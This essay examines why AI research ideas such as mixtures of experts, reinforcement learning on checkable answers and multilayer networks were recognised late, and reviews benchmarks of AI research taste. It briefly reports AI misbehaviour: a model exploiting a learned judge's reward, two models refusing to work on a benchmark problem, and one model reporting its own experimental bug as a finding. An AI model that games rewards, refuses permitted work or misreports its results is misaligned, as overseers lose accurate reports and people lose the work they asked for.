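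Shazeer and colleagues also tested a model with only four experts, all of them always active. It did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same amount of arithmetic, so the gain came from having many experts to choose from. But the researchers dealt with all the engineering problems together, so their results do not show which ones an earlier laboratory could have left unsolved. Graphics cards caused some of these problems. An ordinary processor in 1991 could easily skip an expert, but there was little data that would have made thousands of experts worthwhile.

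Measuring the delay from 1991 overstates it, because the early models ran every expert on every input and so saved no compute. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues suggested running only some of the experts, four years before this worked at scale. Wide use took longer. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a system from that year for running mixtures of experts at scale, so engineers were still working on the problem five years after Shazeer's paper.

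### Reinforcement learning on answers a computer can check

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a model that did about as well. DeepSeek's model scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and o1 scored 79.2%.

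The simplest version, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human-written solutions to copy. For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a program gives each one a reward, r, mostly for reaching the right result. Training then uses each answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the 16) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards for correctness are equal, so those rewards provide no basis for making any of the answers more likely.

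If a single answer has probability p of being right, the probability of at least one right answer in 16 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance of at least one right answer in 16 |
|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% |

R1-Zero began with an AIME score of 15.6%, so on questions of that difficulty most groups of answers would contain something to learn from. To get the same number of useful groups, a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts would need about 59 times as many questions, and one that is right once in a million would need about 58,000 times as many. Extra compute can therefore make up for a slightly weaker starting model but not for a very weak one.

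R1-Zero had to wait for a strong starting model. Its reinforcement learning method was a simplified version of one that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, and checking an answer against a key needs no recent invention. R1-Zero's score rose to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, which used about $202,000 of processor time. That figure excludes the cost of the starting model, which had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

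Guo and colleagues had already tried reinforcement learning on weaker starting models. Those with 7 billion and 16 billion weights did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion weights or more, but size was not the only factor. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model trained specially for mathematics, reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. Another model with 7 billion weights reached 55.5% by learning to imitate solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written. Small models can therefore carry out this kind of reasoning, and the ones that failed probably found good solutions too rarely to learn from them.

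Guo and colleagues give a similar explanation. Their starting model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and computer code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Its training data also included web pages with some answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped. Qwen2-Math-7B is useful here because it came out a month before o1 and could not have been trained on o1's reasoning.

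A reliable checker was also necessary, though it did not cause the delay. When DeepSeek used a learned model to judge how helpful answers were, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the judge's scoring. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the developers used learned judges only near the end of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), this was feasible only because earlier stages had made the model's reasoning more robust.

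This is the clearest of the three cases of an idea that had to wait. Part of the delay is still unexplained, because GPT-4 appeared 18 months before o1 and may already have been strong enough to start from. OpenAI presumably spent some of those months building o1.

### Searching for combinations

Suppose a laboratory has 100 new ideas, two of which are useless alone but together give a threefold compute-equivalent gain. If the laboratory tests each idea separately, it will use 100 runs and discard both of the ideas that work together. It would find the gain by testing all 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If the gain needed three ideas, the laboratory would have to test up to 161,700 combinations.

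| Search | Number of runs | Time at 12 runs an hour | Compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ideas | 100 | 8 hours | 10²¹ |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 17 days | 5 × 10²² |
| All triples | 161,700 | 18 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The times in the table assume one copy of Karpathy's agent, so 100 copies, each with its own graphics processor, could test every triple in under six days. With the larger runs in the last column, testing every triple would take nearly three times the compute that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Noise adds a little more compute, because the laboratory would need to rerun the false alarms. If 1% of useless pairs look good by chance, the search through pairs produces about 50 of them.

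Testing several ideas at once should take fewer runs. If each run includes ten of the 100 ideas, chosen at random, the chance that both useful ones are among them is (10 × 9) ÷ (100 × 99), or 1 in 110. The gain should then appear after 110 runs on average, and removing the ten ideas one at a time identifies the pair. This assumes that the other eight do no harm. If each has a 10% chance of spoiling the run, the average rises to about 256 runs, still far fewer than the 4,950 needed to test every pair separately.

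This supports Patel's argument for searching through combinations by machine. Such a search should find cases like the larger step size that worked only with normalisation. How many threefold gains remain to be found is unclear, since Gundlach and colleagues found that combined gains were smaller than the product of the single gains.

The search also depends on somebody having chosen the right 100 ideas. A list of 100,000 ideas from the research literature would have about five billion pairs, a million times as many as the short list. A search of existing ideas also can't find a combination that includes an idea nobody has had yet. For example, a list of published methods in 2014 would not have included batch normalisation.

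An automated researcher can add ideas of its own, and it can easily find a formula as short as max(x, 0) by trying simple ones. Ideas that depart further from existing methods may be much harder to find. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, told Patel that the pace of future progress depends on how far the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, recombining today's methods may not produce that learner.

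Some of the advances an idea needs are too expensive to produce in small experiments. In 2017, a laboratory could have combined reinforcement learning and an answer checker with every other published method and still found little, because nobody had yet trained a language model that could solve enough of the problems.

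## Checking whether researchers ignored evidence they had

Sometimes few researchers took up an idea even though computers were fast enough, a small test would have shown the gain and no other advance was missing. Neglect is then the obvious explanation, but it needs its own evidence, because an error in one of the other checks could also make the delay seem unexplained.

A historian looks for a specific public result that an ordinary laboratory could afford to repeat and that beat the best rival of its day on a task people in the field cared about. The historian then finds out who acted on the result in the next few years and what objections others raised. The record suggests neglect if the doubters could easily have checked their objections and nobody did, but not if experiments of the time supported those objections.

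### What Minsky and Papert proved

The most famous accusation of neglect concerns *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. In the usual story, the book stopped most neural network research for over a decade by proving that networks could not do some very simple tasks.

Rosenblatt's perceptron was a learning machine with a grid of light sensors, a layer of association units that each received signals from some of the sensors, and output units that fired if the weighted sum of signals from the association units passed a threshold. Training changed only the weights in that sum. The first machine, the Mark 1, had 400 sensors and 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 sensors. These figures come from *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with many of the people involved.

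The difficulty is easiest to see with two inputs and one output that should fire when exactly one input is on, a rule called *exclusive or*. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then

w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t

and the output also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this.

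Minsky and Papert extended the argument to whole images by asking how many sensors a single association unit must be connected to. To tell whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one unit connected to every sensor, so the Mark 1 could never have learned to do this for its whole grid. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs at least one unit whose number of connected sensors grows without limit as the grid grows.

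Their proof of the second result, for units that each see only a small circle, resembles the one for exclusive or. They drew a broken figure that becomes connected if either its left end or its right end is changed, but not if both are. To classify these figures correctly, the machine's total must rise above the threshold after either change alone. Making both changes raises the total further, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

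These proofs are correct, but they apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Adding one hidden unit is enough to compute exclusive or. In such a network, each input connects to the output with a weight of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and sends −2 to the output. The output therefore fires when one input is on, because the total is 1, but stays off when both are on, because the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Researchers knew in the early 1960s that hidden units could do this, but not how to find the weights by training.

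Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about larger networks. They proved nothing about whether such networks could learn, and called it an important research problem to find out whether their judgement was right.

### From a proof to a verdict on the field

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people also cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. He complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a first step as the finished design. Bernard Widrow, who had led another of the main neural network groups, thought their book was good mathematics but largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks he had worked on.

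By then few people were left to act on these replies. A group at Stanford Research Institute had dropped neural networks in 1966, when its funding ran out, and moved to robots controlled by *symbolic AI*, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Widrow had turned to antennas and telephone systems. The book was published in 1969, too late to have driven them away, although Olazaran notes that many of its arguments were well known by the mid-1960s.

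Funding probably mattered more. Rosenblatt's main sponsor was the US Office of Naval Research, where Marvin Denicoff remembered having about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared.

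Minsky and Papert were also concerned about funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network groups wanted funds for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert wrote in 1988 that there was "some hostility" behind his and Minsky's research and that they had thought funding was being wasted. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, he retells the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences and warns readers that he is not a neutral observer.

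Rosenblatt's reputation did not help. After a press conference in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt had demonstrated a simulated perceptron that told whether a square was on the left or the right, with 97 of 100 trials correct. It judged similarity by how much two images overlapped, so it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size in varying positions. A fellow scientist remembered Rosenblatt as "a press agent's dream", even though he had complained about the coverage.

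In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) concludes that people came to read the proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI had gained institutions, money and authority. The dates and interviews support much of this. However, Olazaran starts from the principle that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific dispute ends, because the dispute determines which side counts as superior. This principle rules out in advance the conclusion that the doubters had the better evidence.

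A sponsor who refused to pay for a large neural network machine in 1966 had a good case on the evidence of the time. No published network with several trained layers had beaten a rival on an important task, so the sponsor was not ignoring a strong result. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, said that a large machine would have been pointless.

The field's clearer failure was not pursuing the question the book itself had left open. Werbos's thesis contained a method for training the inner layers in 1974, five years after the book called this an important problem. A network for exclusive or has so few weights that almost any computer of 1974 could have trained it, and a success would have been a good reason to doubt that the approach was "sterile". Some of the 12-year delay until the *Nature* paper of 1986 was therefore probably due to neglect. But nobody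 had published this small experiment, so researchers are harder to blame for neglecting it than for ignoring a published result.

### Sending the same paper to two committees

Today, a new machine learning method usually faces its first organised criticism in peer review. Three or four reviewers score each conference paper, and a more senior researcher recommends whether to accept it. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, have twice measured how much the outcome depends on who the reviewers are. Each time, they had two committees independently review the same papers, about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated it in 2021, without telling the reviewers, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become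 More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same figure if committees accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If each committee accepted a share p of papers at random, they would disagree on a share 2p(1 − p), which is 35.1% at the actual acceptance rate of p = 0.227. The committees therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers.

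The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. However, many decisions were close. Disagreement falls to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a borderline rejection counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance.

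More recent studies find a similar amount of luck. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another large conference, to simulate second committees for every year from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it gave 21.9% and the real figure was 26.6%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to measure how often two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better. They agreed 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

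Part of the reason is that reviewers notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits the 2021 reviews into separate claims and estimates that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that a long series of reviewers would eventually raise. When one committee made a claim, the other made it only about a third of the time. The reviewed papers clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms that could be checked against them. A language model made these judgements using the final versions of the papers, so authors may have fixed some of the problems after review.

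Agreement between reviewers would not show that they were right, so Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. They correlated review scores with the logarithm of the citation count, so that a few very famous papers would not dominate. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

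The first correlation understates the reviewers' skill, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Citations also measure popularity, not just merit. Still, Cortes and Lawrence have good reason to conclude that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the strongest. Asking reviewers directly about a paper's likely impact helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.16.

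Luck of this kind cannot hold back an idea for decades. If a good paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference, independent of earlier decisions, the chance of five rejections in a row is only 3%. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared in other publications. Long delays require reviewers to make the *same* mistake, for example because they share a preference for familiar methods or famous names. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), in an experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions significantly more than reviewers who could not.

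### Influential papers that reviewers turned down

In 2013, ICLR's reviewers gave "strong reject" ratings to the first paper on word2vec, according to the forum post *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*. Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The result was public, and repeating it took very little computation. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, 2013) reports learning from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The result was less clearly strong, because the paper claims a record on the researchers' own test set.

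The rejection did little to slow the idea's spread. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, a follow-up by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS the same year and won the conference's Test of Time award in 2023. The forum post mistakenly attributes the award to the rejected paper, which makes the reviewers' mistake look more clear-cut than it was.

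The post *Rejection ≠ Failure* reports a similar case, in which NeurIPS rejected a paper that later won the 2025 Test of Time award at AISTATS, a smaller machine learning conference. The rejected computer vision paper that Hinton recalls is better evidence of neglect, because the reviewer objected to the network learning everything, and that objection would apply however well the network worked.

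Accepted papers can also be overlooked. In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston presented a single neural network for several language tasks at ICML, another leading conference. The paper won the conference's Test of Time award ten years later. Facebook (2018), their employer by then, says the ideas took several years to become mainstream because they were so different from other language research at the time, much of which used shallow methods such as support vector machines. The delay happened even though reviewers had accepted the paper, which makes this a more promising example of community inertia than word2vec. To be sure, one would need to know how far the network beat its rivals in 2008.

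### How quickly computer vision switched

Researchers responded to AlexNet within about a year, faster than we would expect if inertia were the main cause of late recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, calls 2012 a turning point. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, the same type of network as AlexNet, and in 2014 almost all teams did. The contest also grew, from 24 teams in 2013 to 36 teams with 123 entries in 2014.

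Contest teams are not a fair sample of the field, because they want to win and newcomers with no old method to defend can join at any time. Specialists who had spent years designing image features by hand may have taken longer to change. But the contest teams most needed to know what worked, and they changed their methods as soon as they saw a large gain on a task they already cared about. The graphics cards needed to repeat that gain cost about $1,000.

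### Whether the earlier doubt was reasonable

The best evidence available before 2012 was much weaker. In 2010, Cireşan's group beat the record on handwritten digits by only four errors in 10,000 images, and the old record had also been set by a neural network. The speech network of 2009 only slightly beat a system that had taken decades to develop. To conclude from these results that neural networks would soon win at recognising objects in photographs, a vision researcher had to trust that success on digits and speech would carry over, as some correctly did. The field can fairly be accused of ignoring good evidence for only about three of the 26 years between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet.

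The newsletter essay *Technology changes fast* goes further, arguing that in 2006 there was no way to predict which approach to AI would succeed, or whether any would. As a rough measure of what the field then believed in, it uses the share of AI papers that mention Lisp or Prolog, the programming languages of symbolic AI. That share was just under 7% from 1980 to 2009 and 1.5% after 2010. "No way" is too strong, since a few groups did bet on neural networks for stated reasons. But supporters of symbolic AI had been just as confident. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he denied saying it.

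Sponsors could therefore learn little from a researcher's confidence. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers insist that one more year and one more million dollars would have been enough. Some of them may have been right, but to Denicoff they sounded the same as the rest. In hindsight, it is easy to forget the researchers whose programmes led nowhere.

### What an automated researcher could escape or inherit

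An automated researcher should avoid neglect that comes from limited time. It can read old theses and obscure reports, including ones in Finnish, and can check a claim by running the experiment. Repeating word2vec took a day of computing in 2013, and training a network on the exclusive-or function takes almost none. An automated researcher also has no career built on a rival method and no old quarrel with the inventor. Removing authors' names from papers could reduce bias towards famous researchers, though a model may recognise well-known work from its content.

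A language model is much less likely to escape beliefs that most of its sources share. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing theories as evidence for their approach. If a language model had been trained on that year's AI papers, its training data would have included many versions of this argument and very little in defence of neural networks, because the dispute over neural networks had pushed most of the people who would have defended them into other work. If the model had then chosen experiments based on those papers, it would have skipped the ones that could correct its beliefs.

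Running many copies does not solve this, because they share the same training. A formula that Liu and colleagues use for human reviewers shows why. If the average score from m reviewers is the estimate, its expected squared error is

error = (variance of one reviewer ÷ m) + (shared bias)²

Adding reviewers reduces the first term but not the second. In an invented example, human reviewers have a variance of 4 and no shared bias, while copies of an AI model have a variance of only 0.5 but a shared bias of 2 points. Three humans together have an error of 1.3, and a hundred have an error of 0.04. One copy of the model has an error of 4.5, and a hundred copies still have an error of about 4.

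Consistency could therefore make neglect worse. *APRES* (2026) finds that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than human ones. If the models' committees are consistently wrong about an unusual idea, sending it to another one will not help. Cortes and Lawrence point out that some variation between human reviewers is useful because it stops the same type of paper from being rejected every time.

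Checklists that draw reviewers' attention to the same issues involve the same trade-off. In simulated reviews, Liu and colleagues' checklists cut a three-reviewer committee's error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. But "error" here means distance from the average opinion of all suitable reviewers, so a tool that matched that average perfectly in 1970 would probably have given neural networks a low score.

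People or other systems will still decide how much compute an automated researcher gets. Rosenblatt was still building a perceptron in his final years, after most other groups had left, but he had no sponsor for the larger machine he wanted. An AI system with a small budget could be in the same position if its idea needs a large run and the people who approve large runs favour another approach. *Technology changes fast* suggests spending $10,000 on each of 100 ideas instead of $100,000 on each of ten. This protects unpopular ideas that can show their value in small experiments, but each idea gets a tenth of the compute, which may be too little for a method whose advantage appears only at scale.

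## Testing whether AI systems can judge ideas sooner

Someone has to choose which ideas a laboratory pursues, however many there are. Researchers call the skill of choosing problems and experiments, and of reading the results, *research taste*. AI systems with better taste than people could shorten the recognition lag without extra chips, because they would use fewer runs on ideas that fail.

There are two main ways to test whether AI systems can judge ideas sooner. One is to give a system a problem and a compute budget and measure how efficiently it experiments. The other is to give it only the literature up to a certain date, ask which ideas will succeed or what to work on next, and compare its answers with what happened later. The second tests late recognition more directly, but it is much harder to score fairly.

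### Eight problems and 40 hours of computing

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used the first approach in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new problems in machine learning research and keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another that isn't in the test. In the published problem, the experimenter gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese to 12 million of Zulu. The experimenter has to pick 500 million tokens that will teach a small, fixed model to predict good text in all nine languages, each of which counts equally. This requires deciding how strictly to filter each language and how often to repeat the few Zulu pages.

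To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two AI agents. The *Researcher*, the model under test, describes each experiment in words and reads a report of the results. The *Coder*, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. Their recent employers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. The best human attempt at each problem is the expert baseline.

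The main result is the *compute multiplier*:

multiplier = expert's hours to reach score s ÷ model's hours to reach score s

Here s is the worse of the two final scores, and whichever of the two got it counts as having used all 40 hours. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 2. The multiplier compares how long experimenters take to reach the same score, much as the compute-equivalent gain compares how much compute methods need to reach the same performance.

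| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models. The interval for its overall multiplier runs from barely better than the experts to more than four times better, mainly because there are so few problems and a model's multipliers often vary by orders of magnitude between them. The overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so a tenfold increase on one of eight problems would raise it by a third. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were scored on only seven problems because they refused to work on one.

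Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Spending as much on the model as on an expert might widen the model's lead.

### Why final scores did not speed up

The models' final scores, measured relative to the expert's, doubled only about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. The multiplier probably accelerated partly because of how it is calculated. Progress on a problem usually slows down as the hours pass, so the last few points use most of the compute. Suppose an expert reaches 80% of the final score in 10 hours, 90% in 20 hours and 100% in 40. A model that finishes at 80% has a multiplier of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A model that finishes at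 90% has 0.5, and one that finishes at 100% has 1. From the first model to the third, the multiplier quadruples while the final score rises by only a quarter. Steady gains in final scores can therefore look like a sudden acceleration as models approach the expert's level.

Beyond that level, the multiplier depends only on how early a model passes the reference score. A model that matches the expert in 20 hours and then makes no further progress still has a multiplier of 2.

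The content of the models' solutions is consistent with this. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access compare 540 final submissions with the published literature. Many adjusted a standard recipe or combined published methods, and some changed a published method, but none contained a new structural part. None of the experts' submissions did either; 20% adjusted a standard recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed one. The lack of invention may therefore be due to the 40-hour problems as much as to the models.

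The skill also involves interpreting results, which the experts still did better. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### What a problem solved in days leaves out

TasteVal gives the experimenter a worthwhile problem and, in most runs, a reliable score. Computer vision researchers in 2005 had plenty of scores to improve, but they lacked a good reason to use neural networks instead of support vector machines, and no result available within a week would have given them one.

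To see how much the clean score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems, telling the models only that a scoring method existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. The 0.54 is also a harsh comparison, because the experts could see the score when they worked.

The budget rules out other kinds of discovery. If an H100 runs at 40% of its maximum speed, 40 hours provide about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations for all the experiments together. For example, runs that small would hardly have shown how much Kaplan's mistaken rule for sizing language models hurt performance. A method that needs a part nobody has invented would also do badly, however carefully the experimenter read the results.

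One of TasteVal's side experiments comes closer to judging an idea in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts and asked models to predict each score from the experiment's description and the scores before it. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed half the gap between these two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030. But these experiments were mostly small steps within a single project, and predicting their results is much easier than predicting which of two research programmes will be ahead in ten years.

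### Automated research in daily use

Karpathy's autoresearch agent is a practical example of a search with a single score. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days in March 2026 and found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the changes cut training time by 11%, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.1. This measures how well an agent can improve one number by editing 630 lines of code. The gain carried over to a larger model, which is encouraging, but the increase in size was small.

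Critics replied that AutoML, a family of programs that automatically search for better model designs and settings, had done this for years. Kahn explains that these programs tend to use random variations or evolutionary algorithms to decide what to try. Karpathy answered that neural architecture search, one of these older methods, was far weaker than a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. This matters for old ideas because only the language model could read a neglected paper and try its method.

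Such agents can still get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at very different scores, and that a lot of extra compute does not close the gap because each run keeps returning to similar solutions. He copied the agent's files into several parallel runs, erased the conversation so far from each, and continued with whichever did best. Across 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 44% over picking the best of several ordinary runs with the same total compute. Evidently the agents could find better solutions, but their own earlier reasoning had held them back, much as inertia holds back a research community on a larger scale.

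In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that took two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). That October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These figures cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, the rise understates progress. If they delegate only what they expect the agents to manage, the success rates overstate how well the agents would do on a random task. The researchers had also already decided that the work was worth doing.

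Epoch AI's test of models on its own work requires more judgement, since one task is to plan a research project. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, and none met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

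A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the requirements on the marking scheme, not that it was 65% of the way to being usable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a typical failure from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A researcher who makes the same mistake when testing a neglected idea will blame the idea for a fault in the experiment.

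### Predicting the papers of 2026

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a fixed collection of papers published up to the end of 2025, with between 30,000 and 95,000 papers for each of four research areas. AI agents searched the collection and wrote research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in the same area between January and August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all.

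A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed under each heading. Agreement counts for more under headings where it is rarer. If a share p of the human papers match another human paper under a heading, that heading has a weight of −log₂ p. Among papers on machine learning systems, 42.6% share a motivation with another paper and only 4.0% share an approach, so the weights are 1.2 for motivation and 4.6 for approach.

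The human papers serve as the baseline. By this weighted measure, the other 2026 papers cover only 11% to 14% of the content of a typical paper. The AI proposals reached about 18% of that human level on average, and 26% on citing the same earlier work. The table gives the share of 2026 papers in machine learning systems that had a match, with each AI agent working on an assigned topic. The last column is the average overall rating from a blind review that covered all four areas.

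| Source of the ideas | Same problem | Same motivation | Same approach | Same plan | Experts' rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July 2026 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 46.9 |

The humans had more chances to match, because each group of AI agents wrote 300 proposals, while each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers. But when Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, the matches soon levelled off far below the human level. The four models released in 2026 also matched fewer ideas than the two older ones, even though they may have been trained on some of the papers they were supposed to anticipate.

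In the blind review, eleven experienced reviewers read 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers. They rated the proposals almost as highly as the papers for presentation, but 20 points lower for their chance of success. That gap was 26 points for proposals that resembled no human paper and 15 points for those that did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

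That is probably right for most of them, but the comparison favours the papers. Researchers had already tested the papers' ideas and dropped those that failed, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. Those scores are only the reviewers' estimates of how likely each idea was to succeed.

A more serious problem for the benchmark is that Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model in the table but received the worst ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and was rated close to the human papers. If matching measured good judgement, Llama 4 Scout should have been rated higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One possible reason for the mismatch is that vague proposals are easier to match, at least on the problem and the motivation.

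### Rewarding agreement with the field

Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure only how well a system predicts what researchers do next. If someone had compared proposals based on the computer vision literature up to the end of 2004 with the papers of 2005, another variation on support vector machines would have matched many of those papers. A plan to train a large neural network on graphics cards would have matched almost none, although that approach won the object-recognition contest seven years later. A test that scores agreement with the next year's papers therefore penalises the judgement that would have shortened the delay.

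Citations have the same weakness. TastyBench, from December 2025, is one of the earlier tests that Jaffe and Sherburn describe as looking back at finished papers. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gathered citations over their first 15 months. It then gave AI models descriptions of two of the ideas at a time, without results, and asked which would do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. When Gemini could read the whole introductions and methods sections, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking, but those sections often hint at how well a method worked.

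A 15-month window is too short to detect an idea that takes ten years to catch on. TastyBench also started from papers with at least 20 citations, which excludes failures and good papers that were neglected. A model that did well would have learned to predict which papers will soon become popular, and papers attract citations partly because they are already popular.

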